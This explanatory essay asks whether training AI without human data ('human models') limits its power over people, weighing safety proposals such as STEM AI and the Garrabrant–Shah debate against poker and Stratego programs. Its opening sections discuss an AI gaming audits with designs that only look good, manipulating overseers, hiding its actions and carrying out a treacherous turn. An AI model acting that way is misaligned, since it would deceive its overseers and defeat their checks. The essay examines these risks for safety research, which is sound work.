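# Does Excluding Human Data Limit an AI's Ability to Outplay People?

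## The proposal to keep AI systems from learning about people

An AI system that learns from text, video or records of behaviour also learns a lot about people. A language model, for example, trains by predicting the next word of novels, arguments and customer complaints, and its predictions improve as it gets better at capturing what the writers would think and say. AI safety researchers use the term human model for whatever in a system lets it predict how people in particular will think or act. Human models make AI useful because most requests make sense only to a system that can work out what the person wants. They also make it easier for a system to mislead the people who supervise it, so a few researchers have proposed building very capable systems without them. Developers would train this kind of system, called a domain-restricted AI, on one subject, such as mathematics or engineering,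 and deliberately leave out other knowledge.

Advocates of the proposal hope, in part, that an AI that knows nothing about people could not outmanoeuvre them. Game-playing programs offer a way to test this, because several have beaten the best human players without training on human games. How much this counts against the proposal depends on what its advocates expect an AI's ignorance of people to prevent, and they expect several different things.

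### Early versions of the idea

A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford describes how developers might build superhuman problem-solvers for particular fields while restricting what those systems know. It distinguishes knowledge from the capacity to learn, since a system can be an excellent learner and still hold very little information. Engineers could then limit the information a system receives for each task and restart it from a saved copy afterwards, so that it retains none of that information.

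At about the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the restriction to minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, which hosted explanatory essays about mathematics and AI, describes an AI kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and "behaviorist" refers to the school of psychology that avoided talk of people's inner lives. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would make the AI less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers. He also hoped it would keep the AI from simulating a person in such detail that the simulation could itself suffer, and from reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. The AI could still understand material objects and technology,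 which Yudkowsky thought would be enough for it to have a very large impact.

Keeping an AI from learning about one subject is hard because facts about that subject are connected to facts about others. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how anyone would build an AI that predicts everything superbly except the contents of one basement. Because the basement affects other things the AI has to predict, a simple ban on modeling it would probably lead the AI to build something that served the same purpose without technically being a model of the basement. He raised the same problem with a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime, even if someone asks for the product of 3 and 111. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he noted that a practical safety measure might need only a rough exclusion.

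Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, left a sceptical comment under the genie article on Arbital. He doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to picture an AI that its makers could control well enough only as long as it didn't think about people. He thought such a design had something deeply wrong with it that would cause harm one way or another.

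### Audits, bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the fullest case for the proposal four years later, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They observed that nearly all practical work on AI safety relied on teaching a system what people want, by having it learn from their choices, approval or behaviour. They asked other researchers to work on methods that don't rely on this, and gave three main reasons.

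Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate their argument about audits with a city that wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers run the AI on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI has no human model, the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good, because the AI had no means of aiming at appearance separately. An AI with a human model could instead produce a bad design that people will take for a good one. The inspectors cannot easily catch this, since they judge with the same human judgement that the AI has learned to predict. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the two AIs to a student who studies the material and one who studies past exam papers. As the second student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

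Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the designs an AI might produce is good, and every good design looks good. If one in ten bad designs also looks good, then 20 of every 28 good-looking designs are good, or about 71%. If the AI knows how to make nine in ten bad designs look good, only 20 of every 92 good-looking designs are good, or about 22%, even though the inspectors see a good-looking design in both cases.

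Leaving out the human model does not remove this pressure completely. Each time engineers reject a strange design and repair the AI, they also select for versions that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it much weaker, because it acts once per round of repairs, while a human model brings the pressure inside the AI's own search for an answer. They also grant that a transit system for human passengers is hard to specify without telling the AI something about humans, so the independence of the audit is a matter of degree.

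The argument about bugs applies when researchers have a correct theory of safe AI but make mistakes in carrying it out. If a system knows in detail what people value, a mistake can lead it to use that knowledge against them. A puzzle-solving program whose objective has the wrong sign will do badly at puzzles, but the same error in a program that aims to satisfy human values will make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Others could also threaten a system that cares about human values in order to extract something from it. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is only about the very worst outcomes, which they expect to depend on information in human models, whatever the chance of a catastrophe.

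The risk of manipulation is the reason that matters most for games. A good psychological model would make it much easier for a system to break into computers, conceal what it is doing or manipulate its overseers, because the model can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to different behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people well could produce one that manipulates them. They say a psychological model makes these actions "easier" without claiming that it is necessary, so a system ignorant of people might be handicapped but still able to win.

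Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider the arguments for the proposal decisive, and they described its difficulties. A system that knows nothing of human wishes needs someone to state its tasks exactly, and exact statements usually leave out something that people care about. Even a superb theorem-prover does not obviously lead to a good future. Still, Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to model people either very well or not at all, so they thought a project should decide early which to do.

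### A model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a plan for machine learning and called it STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect the inner workings of a neural network, to check that the model considers nothing else. The expected benefit is that the model would be unable "to trick us to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour.

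Hubinger assessed each proposal by asking whether the goal that training rewards would be good if the model fully pursued it, whether the model would in fact pursue it, whether a leading developer could afford the training, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want from advanced AI. STEM AI does poorly on the first question. Hubinger expected the best possible STEM problem-solver to be at odds with people, since almost any ambitious aim is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. The plan therefore depends on the model never considering anything outside its subject. Even that may not be enough, because a model that considers only permitted problems could create another model that considers forbidden ones.

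STEM AI could bring enormous economic gains and cure major illnesses through work on protein folding or nanotechnology. But a system that must not think about people cannot help align other AI systems with them, which Hubinger considered a serious defect. STEM AI might speed up the development of advanced AI without contributing to its safety.

Developers have since tested ways to keep dangerous technical knowledge, though not knowledge of people, out of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text. Its strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that actively push a model away from the unwanted material, using medical knowledge as the test. At one billion parameters, a model trained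 this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with the filter alone. Exclusion during training therefore makes a subject harder to learn later. Knowledge of people is harder to exclude than medicine, because a filter can remove medical papers and keep the rest of the text, but nearly all text shows how people think.

### The objection from oversight

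Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the plan's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and he debated it with Garrabrant in front of an audience. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript.

Their disagreement centered on two ways of giving an AI feedback. A trainer can check only results, such as whether a circuit works or a proof is valid, or can also judge the reasoning that led to them. Several leading safety plans depend on judging the reasoning. In iterated amplification, for example, people break a hard question into easier ones with help from the AI, and the AI learns to imitate the outcome. Garrabrant pointed out that people who oversee reasoning put a lot of themselves into it, even when the task is differential equations. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. He said results can be largely independent of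 people, but feedback on reasoning will carry information about them, and the AI will pick it up. For a physics system, he guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information by ten, though he admitted he had made that number up. For a system that does sales or marketing, it might add 1%, since the task itself already teaches the system about people.

The objection is strong because developers who want a system without a human model must give up human oversight of how it reasons. The system then has to discover good reasoning through a long search, similar to evolution, and it may think in ways that nobody understands. Shah considered oversight more promising. After accounting for the chance that a plan works at all, he put iterated amplification more than two orders of magnitude ahead.

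Garrabrant did not deny the drawback. He replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and that neither man knew enough to say which was worse. A system that reasons in an alien way is hard to understand, while one that reasons about people under human oversight looks much the same inside whether it is honest or dishonest. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling a model that legitimately predicts its overseer from one that does so to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about people would give inspectors a boundary they could check. He said that since 2019 this had become his main reason for the proposal, ahead of those in the earlier essay. He also wanted work on both approaches, because he was not satisfied with either.

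The disagreement depends on how well people will be able to inspect AI reasoning. Shah was more optimistic about this than Garrabrant, so he saw less need for such a blunt rule. He mostly accepted that a physics system only somewhat smarter than people would be safer without knowledge of them. It could not carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its makers, because success would require a model of those makers. He expected this protection to fail for far more capable systems. A system that seeks more resources has a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he wanted to rely on a system without knowledge of people only until it had produced something that made the next steps safer.

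An audience member asked whether an AI that reasons about agents in general, but has never learned that humans exist, could still attack whoever is running it. Garrabrant called thinking about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary", and worried that any very powerful system might need to do it. Shah said that a developer who keeps an AI from learning about people should probably keep it from reasoning about agents too.

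### What the game-playing programs challenge

Game-playing programs have the capacity that the questioner described. A program that trains only against artificial opponents can acquire a generic opponent model, an ability to predict and respond to an adversary, without any human examples. Garrabrant mentioned a Go program as proof that useful AI can do without a human model, but the program is also a problem for his side of the argument, because it can defeat people without knowing about them. If agents trained only against artificial opponents can beat the best human players, leaving out human data may limit strategic ability very little.

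How much this matters depends on which of two claims the proposal needs:

- Claim A: excluding human data limits an AI's skill in contests with people.
- Claim B: excluding human data limits an AI's ability to manipulate people.

Shah's remark that a treacherous turn requires a human model is a version of claim A, and Hubinger's remark about tricking people fits claim B. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation mixes the two claims, since it covers both finding a loophole in a security system, which is a contest, and talking a guard into opening the door, which is manipulation.

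A program can do very well in contests and still be unable to manipulate anyone. A good chess move is good whoever the opponent is, but persuading an engineer to skip a safety check takes words the engineer will believe, which a program can't learn from chess. Victories by self-taught programs are therefore evidence against claim A but barely test claim B. Evidence on claim B has to come from settings where success depends on what people believe, whom they trust or which habits they share. Both claims could also be partly true. Without human data, a program might beat most people but not the best, or might need far more practice to beat the best.

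### Terms from game theory and training

A zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round is zero-sum, because the loser pays the winner. The sale of a used car is not zero-sum, because the buyer and seller can both benefit.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. A noughts-and-crosses program might begin with random moves, play both sides of many thousands of games, and become more likely to repeat the moves that led to wins. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the two are always well matched. Self-play can also cycle through strategies without making the agent stronger. A rock-paper-scissors agent that favours rock learns to beat its copy with paper, then learns scissors to beat paper, then returns to rock.

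League training addresses this by having the agent play a varied pool of artificial opponents, some of them built to find the main agent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the pool would keep the old player that favored rock and the old one that favored paper, and add a player trained only to beat whatever throw the main agent currently overuses. The main agent can at least break even against all of them only by mixing its throws evenly.

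That even mixture is an equilibrium strategy, which means that in a two-player zero-sum game no opponent can gain an advantage over it, even knowing it in full. Someone who has read the program's code and knows that it throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each still can't gain an advantage, because the next throw is random. In a fair game, a player who follows such a strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent. Because the strategy depends only on the rules, two-player zero-sum games are the easiest place for a program without human data to succeed and the hardest place for claim A to hold.

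Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. It is how much the best possible opponent could win against it. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, which favours neither side, one can write it as

exploitability(s) = the maximum, over all opposing strategies t, of u(t, s),

where u(t, s) is the average winnings of t against s. Take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best reply is always paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 dollars a round. The player's exploitability is 0.25. The even mixture has an exploitability of zero.

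An unexploitable player may still win less than it could. Against someone who always throws rock, playing rock, paper and scissors equally often breaks even on average, while playing paper wins every round. Departing from equilibrium to win more from a particular opponent's habits is called exploiting the opponent. It also makes a program vulnerable, since one that switches to paper can lose to an opponent who switches to scissors. A model of human play would be most useful here because a program could use it to predict an opponent's habits before the first round. Without one, the program has to find those habits during the match or forgo the extra wins.

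### How human information gets into a program

Developers often say that a game-playing program learned "from scratch", but the phrase covers very different amounts of human help. Information from people can reach a program in three ways.

- Recorded play or text. The program imitates moves from human games, or learns from what people wrote. A chess program that starts by predicting the moves of grandmasters takes in their knowledge of chess and their habits together.
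- Human opponents in training. The program plays against people and adjusts to the results. It never needs to see a recorded game, and it can still learn what people tend to do.
- Human knowledge built into features, rewards or curricula. Features are the quantities that designers choose to compute from a position and feed to the program. Rewards can include points for intermediate successes, such as capturing a piece, as well as for winning. A curriculum is the order in which the program meets its training tasks. Designers who tell a chess program that a rook is worth five pawns save it a long stretch of discovery.

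Human data means material from recordings of people or from human opponents in training. Built-in knowledge differs because it is usually about the game and not the players. The value of a rook helps a program play chess but is almost no help in predicting how a person will respond to a threat. A program with plenty of built-in knowledge and no human data can therefore be good evidence against claim A, although it is poor evidence that machines learn games without human help.

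Matches against people after training do not count as human data if the program learns nothing from them. Testing several versions against human players and keeping the most successful is a grey area. No version learns from a person, but the results against people determine which one is kept. Similarly, engineers who keep repairing a transit-planning AI until its designs satisfy them are selecting for designs that satisfy them.

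## Poker: winning without a model of the opponent, and what it costs

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Neither program learned its strategy from human games, although knowledge of people seems important in poker, where players hide their cards, bluff and study each other's betting for habits. For two players, game theory explains how this is possible and what winnings a program gives up when it knows nothing about its opponent.

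### The equilibrium guarantee

Let u(s, t) again be the average winnings of strategy s against strategy t, so that in a two-player zero-sum game the opponent wins −u(s, t). An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, s* and t*, such that neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. The amount u(s*, t*) is the value of the game, v. An equilibrium strategy earns at least this much against everybody:

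u(s*, t) ≥ v for every opposing strategy t.

At equilibrium the opponent wins −v, and switching from t* to some other t cannot raise that amount, so −u(s*, t) ≤ −v. Reversing the signs gives the inequality, u(s*, t) ≥ v. This holds even if the opponent is irrational, doesn't play t* or isn't human. The game does have to be zero-sum, because then an opponent can reduce the player's winnings only by increasing its own, which it cannot do by switching away from t*.

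It also makes no difference if the two sides have worked out different equilibria. Suppose a second equilibrium, (s′, t′), has value v′. Against t′, s* earns at least v, and s′ earns at least as much as s*, so v′ ≥ v. The same argument with the equilibria swapped gives v ≥ v′, so the two values are equal.

No program can compute an exact equilibrium for a game as large as full poker, so what matters in practice is exploitability. For a strategy s in a game of value v, this is

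e = v − the minimum, over all opposing strategies t, of u(s, t).

So u(s, t) ≥ v − e for every t. Two-player poker favours one seat, but the players swap seats after every hand, so the value averages zero and a program loses at most e per hand on average.

### Which mistakes pay an equilibrium player

Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The even mixture earns nothing on average from this person, because every throw breaks even against it. A player who always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of $0.10 a round. But a person who expects paper can throw scissors and win a dollar every round. The paper player therefore risks $1 to gain $0.10, which is worthwhile only if the chance that the person has caught on is below one in eleven.

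Now add a fourth option, "pass", which ties with itself and loses to the other three. The equilibrium is still the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, since nobody should pass. If the person passes 10% of the time, the equilibrium player wins a dollar in those rounds and breaks even in the rest, so it earns an average of 10 cents a round without knowing anything about the person.

Equilibrium play therefore profits from only some human errors. It gains when a person chooses an action that loses against the equilibrium strategy, such as passing, but not when a person mixes reasonable actions in the wrong proportions.

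Poker has many mistakes that lose money against an equilibrium player and many that don't. In the last round of betting, with $100 in the pot, a player whose hand cannot win if the opponent calls can either give up or bluff by betting another $100. If the opponent calls half the time, which is the equilibrium rate here, the bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, so on average it earns the same as giving up. A person who always bluffs in this spot will therefore earn as much against an equilibrium player as a person who never does, although an opponent who knew their habits would always call the first person's bets and fold to the second's. But calling a bet with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff loses money against any opponent.

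### Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares five public ones, which appear in stages between four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to everything they have. The two-player no-limit game has about 10^161 decision points, so nobody can work through all of them even once. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus to get close to an equilibrium, and they report that its techniques use neither expert knowledge of poker nor human data.

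They began with a smaller version of the game that treats similar bets as the same and similar hands as the same. A bet of $101 becomes a bet of $100, and the 2.4 billion possible hands on the last betting round fall into 1.25 million groups. Most of the bet sizes in this smaller game were ones that earlier poker programs commonly used, so they count as built-in knowledge.

Libratus then played the smaller game against itself, starting with random choices, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program calculates what each alternative to its decisions would have won. Suppose it had been folding, calling and raising equally often, and that folding would have lost $1, calling won $5 and raising lost $4. The average result is zero, so it adds −1, +5 and −4 to running totals for the three actions, called regrets. In the most common version, the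 program then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to the size of the regret, so here it would call. Its opponent is a copy that learns in the same way. If the program bluffs too often, the copy starts to call more and bluffing stops being profitable. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies played during training approaches an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint. Libratus followed it in the early betting rounds, and from the third round on it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. Earlier programs did this too, but they assumed that the opponent would stick to the blueprint, so an opponent could beat them by playing differently. Libratus looked for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards they held. The method relies on estimates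 of what each of the opponent's hands is worth. Brown and Sandholm proved that if these estimates are off by at most Δ, the final strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available.

Poker researchers measure results in mbb, or thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folded every hand of the two-player game would lose 750 mbb a hand. In a variant small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, Brown and Sandholm found that recomputing in this way cut it from 1,465 to 119 mbb a hand. The full game is too large for that calculation, so they had to test Libratus by having it play.

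The match in January 2017 lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. The opponents were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in this form of poker. They shared a $200,000 prize pool, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand and finished ahead of each player individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the p-value is 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb and a 95% range of roughly 70 to 225, and even 70 would be a comfortable win. Both sides changed their play during the match, so Brown and Sandholm present the p-value only as a guide to how much luck was involved.

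### Whether the professionals' bets were human data

Libratus changed its strategy during the match in response to the professionals' play. In the first two betting rounds, it rounded any unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in its blueprint, which left small gaps that the professionals could look for. Each day, it chose three first-round bet sizes based on how often the four professionals together had used them and how far they were from those already in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight, and by morning it had updated the blueprint with those that were good enough.

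The opponents' bet sizes count as human data under the definition used here, which includes playing against people during training. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, a summary for a conference demonstration, describe the module as improving the strategy "based on opponent behavior". But the amount of data was tiny, at most 57 numbers from three bet sizes a night for 19 nights. The program used them to choose which situations to study, not to learn how people behave there. The responses still came from self-play against the strongest opponent the program could simulate. Brown and Sandholm point out that the repairs work against any opponent, which would not be true if Libratus had learned the habits of these four.

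One riskier version of the repair came closer to a human model. The overnight calculation normally let the simulated opponent choose between the new bet size and a standard one, but this version left out the standard size and so assumed that the opponent would always bet the new amount. Brown and Sandholm call it "even exploitative", and Libratus used it only against opponents who chose the new size most of the time.

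The match does not measure how much the repairs were worth, because the professionals played only a version of Libratus that repaired itself. It does show how a program that starts without data about people can acquire some during play, since the professionals' search for weaknesses showed Libratus where to look for them.

### Pluribus at six-player tables

Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed the blueprint for Pluribus entirely by self-play, using no records of games played by humans or earlier programs. Pluribus then kept to one approach throughout and did not adjust to its human opponents' tendencies. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

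It also played without the guarantee, because the proof depends on there being only two players. With three or more, money that one opponent loses by playing badly can go to another opponent, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can end up worse off. Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several people each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any of the infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements is an equilibrium. If each person works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, they probably won't be evenly spaced. The self-play method also hasn't been proven to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm dropped the theoretical target and instead asked whether the program consistently beat good players.

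After the first betting round, Pluribus searched for a better strategy than its blueprint, allowing for what the other players might do later in the hand. It considered four strategies for each player: the blueprint, and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. These form a very simple, generic opponent model, made without reference to people. To avoid giving its cards away, Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it might be holding before it acted on the one it had.

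Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the main one, five professionals from a group of 13 played at a table with one copy of Pluribus each day, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. All 13 had won more than $1 million at poker, and the group included the four who had lost to Libratus. Each used a fixed alias, so the players could track one another's tendencies, including the program's. The professionals split $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck of the cards.

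The other format put one professional at a table with five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude against the human, since none of them knew who its opponents were. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands and lost an average of 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 mbb a hand and Ferguson 25, though Ferguson's loss alone was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

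These margins are much less certain than the one for Libratus. The reported p-values, 0.028 and 0.014, come from one-sided tests of whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided 95% range runs from about −1 to 97 mbb for the main format and from about 3 to 61 for the other. Pluribus was probably the stronger player, since it came out ahead in both experiments and a win rate near 48 mbb would be very high against professionals. But the professionals had only 10,000 hands to look for flaws in a strategy that never changed, and there was no theorem bounding how bad those flaws could be.

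Six-player poker may also be closer to the two-player game than it sounds. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the first betting round, so many hands soon come down to two people. They chose Liar's Poker instead because everyone stays in until the end. Each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how many times a digit appears in all the hands combined. The next player must bid higher or challenge.

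The program Solly learned a reduced form of the game by self-play. It then played 100 hands in each format against seven people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s.

| Format | Hands Solly won | Average winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 48% | −$4 | $10 |
| Two players, five digits each | 55% | +$10 | $10 |
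| Three players, three digits each | 54% | +$17 | $15 |

Dewey and colleagues describe this as play at an elite human level. The results fit that description but don't show that Solly was better than its human opponents, since a player of equal skill could easily have produced any of the three. An artificial opponent trained specifically to beat Solly won $12 per 100 hands from it in the smallest game, so Solly had weaknesses that the traders did not exploit in the time they had.

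Solly also played 1,000 hands against each of two language models from that year, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, but they bid by calculating probabilities, generally as if nobody was bluffing. A system can hold a lot of information about people and use little of it in a contest. Programs without human data have had much more trouble in games such as Diplomacy, which have more than two players and also depend on alliances and conversation.

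### Exploiting an opponent and being exploitable

All of these programs gave up the winnings that a model of the opponent could have brought, and the amount depends on the opponent. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that in the early computer poker competitions, the event that rewarded total winnings went two years in a row to programs that lost to some of their rivals but won enough from the weakest entrants to finish first. An equilibrium player would have beaten or tied with everyone on average and could still have finished behind those winners.

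A player can win less from a strong opponent. Johanson and Bowling tried to exploit a program that was slightly too aggressive at limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. No strategy in their simplified version of the game could win more than 28 thousandths of a bet per hand from it. For comparison, a strong player can hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from an opponent. Luck affects results so much that it can take more than a million hands to confirm a difference of 10 thousandths.

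An exploiter also has to learn the opponent's habits before it can profit from them. The simplest approach is to record what the opponent does and compute the best reply, but that reply can lose badly if the record is wrong or the opponent changes. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a compromise, which is to solve a version of the game in which the opponent must follow the recorded habits with some probability p and may otherwise play as well as possible. The solution is an equilibrium if p is 0 and the best reply to the record if p is 1. However, a single p applies the same confidence to every part of the record. When Johanson and Bowling tested the method with fewer than 100,000 observed hands, relying more on the record made the program easier to exploit and reduced its winnings, until it did worse than an equilibrium player. Each professional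 in the Libratus match played about 30,000 hands, in a much larger game.

Their own method, the data-biased response, sets the confidence separately for each situation. If the program has seen the opponent in a situation n times, one version trusts the record there with probability

P = P_max × n / (1 + n),

where P_max is a ceiling that the designer chooses. With a ceiling of 0.9, the program gives the record no weight in a situation it has never seen, 0.45 after one observation and about 0.82 after ten. Wherever it lacks evidence it assumes a perfect opponent and falls back on equilibrium play. In the tests, another version of the rule, which raised the confidence in equal steps over ten observations, was useful with any amount of data. With 100 or 1,000 observed hands it gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable.

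These conditions favored the program. It saw both players' cards after every observed hand, whereas real players often fold without showing theirs. Most of the observations came from games against an artificial opponent that never folded, which pushed the target into situations it would otherwise have avoided. The target also kept a fixed strategy, while a professional would change theirs.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked whether a player could exploit an opponent without taking any risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) summarises their answer: in a repeated game, a player can depart from equilibrium and keep its guarantee if the amount it is willing to risk changes as the game goes on. In the game with the "pass" option, each pass by the person leaves the equilibrium player a dollar better off than the guarantee requires. After two passes, the player can throw paper for two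 rounds against the person who favours rock. If the person answers with scissors both times, the player loses the two dollars and goes back to the even mixture, no worse off than the guarantee promised. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move loses money on average against the even mixture, so the player never has a surplus to risk and the even mixture is the only safe strategy.

Safe exploitation has worked mainly in tiny games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) adapts it for players who start from an approximate equilibrium, the only kind anyone has for full poker, but tests it on variants of Kuhn poker, which normally has three cards. Brown and Sandholm left exploitation out of Pluribus for a similar reason, writing that existing methods needed too many hands to match human ability outside small games.

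A human model might spare a program that wait, but recent experiments suggest that artificial opponents can provide some of the same preparation. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, and gave it a record of all the earlier hands in the session. In Leduc hold'em, another miniature form of poker, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from weak opponents, while a program trained only on a league of its own past versions won about 0.5. It did about as well against flawed players it had never met, and it gave up little against an equilibrium player. A program can thus learn to spot and punish habits from a generic opponent model. But Murgoci and colleagues designed the flawed players to resemble common human types, such as the over-aggressive and the over-cautious, so the training still included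 human knowledge, and this was knowledge about players, unlike the value of a rook.

Trying to exploit an opponent remains risky when the opponent's flaws are small. The agent in *StratFormer* (2026) earned 0.171 less per hand than equilibrium play would have on the same deals against an opponent that called slightly too often, and 0.050 less against an equilibrium player. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) warns that exploiting programs are vulnerable to errors in their models and to opponents who deceive them. It adds that a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone may still be exploitable, because its equilibrium is only approximate.

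None of these experiments on exploitation used human opponents, and neither Libratus nor Pluribus was compared with a version that had a human model. The matches therefore show that a program can beat professionals without one, but not how much one would have added. Measuring that would be expensive. As the *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) explains, top professionals expect to be paid as much as they could earn in high-stakes games, and separating skill from luck takes a great many hands. Researchers now mostly compare programs with one another. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that the strongest current program beats Slumbot, which won the last annual competition between poker programs in 2018, by 194 ± 41 mbb a hand. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play 900,000 hands against each other, and showed them every card after each hand to help them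 learn their opponents' habits. After consulting professional players, they still told the models to begin from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

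## Stratego: learning to bluff without people

A poker program can consider every hand its opponent might hold because there are only 1,326. In Stratego, a board wargame, players see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are, and each side can arrange its army in more than 10^33 ways. The equilibrium guarantee still applies because Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, but for years no program came close enough to an equilibrium to beat the best people. In 2025 Ataraxos, a program trained only against itself, beat the most successful player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

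### The rules and the hidden armies

Each player secretly places 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. Most pieces have a rank, up to 10 for the Marshal. The players take turns moving one piece by one square, though Scouts, which rank 2, can move any distance in a straight line. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both do if the ranks are equal. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the Marshal if it attacks first. Bombs never move, and Miners can clear them. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move, often after hundreds of moves.

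The best poker programs choose a move by considering every private hand that fits what both players have seen. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the computation this requires grows with the amount of hidden information. The approach is practical for two private cards in poker but infeasible for 40 unidentified pieces in Stratego.

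### Why bluffing seemed to need psychology

A bluff misleads the opponent about what a piece is, so bluffing well would seem to require some understanding of how the opponent thinks. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, described real life as consisting of bluffing and of "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) quote this remark in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to explain why Stratego is hard for machines.

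Game theory also gives a reason to doubt that psychology is necessary. Suppose Blue has an unidentified piece near Red's Colonel, which ranks 8, and Red has worked out that it is either the Marshal or one of Blue's eight Scouts, with each of the nine equally likely. Blue can chase the Colonel or leave it alone. If Blue chases, Red can retreat, which costs Red one point, or attack. Attacking gains Red one point if the piece is a Scout and loses five if it is the Marshal. (The values are invented.)

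If Blue chased only with the Marshal, Red would always retreat, and Blue could gain a point each time by chasing with Scouts too. If Blue always chased with both, Red would attack every time and come out ahead. At equilibrium, Blue always chases with the Marshal and chases with a Scout a quarter of the time. One chase in three is then with the Marshal, so Red loses a point if it retreats and an average of one point if it attacks (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 5 = −1). Red attacks half the time, so chasing with a Scout gains Blue nothing on average, and Blue has no reason to do it more or less often.

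Two copies of a program can find this balance by trial and error, as Libratus did in poker, without any information about how people react to threats.

### DeepNash

DeepMind's program DeepNash was the first to play Stratego at the level of human experts. It learned by self-play with no human games, and it picked its moves straight from a neural network without looking ahead. Perolat and colleagues had to stop self-play from cycling. Their method changes the reward for each move:

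modified reward = reward − η × log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η × log(ρ(b)/ρ_ref(b)).

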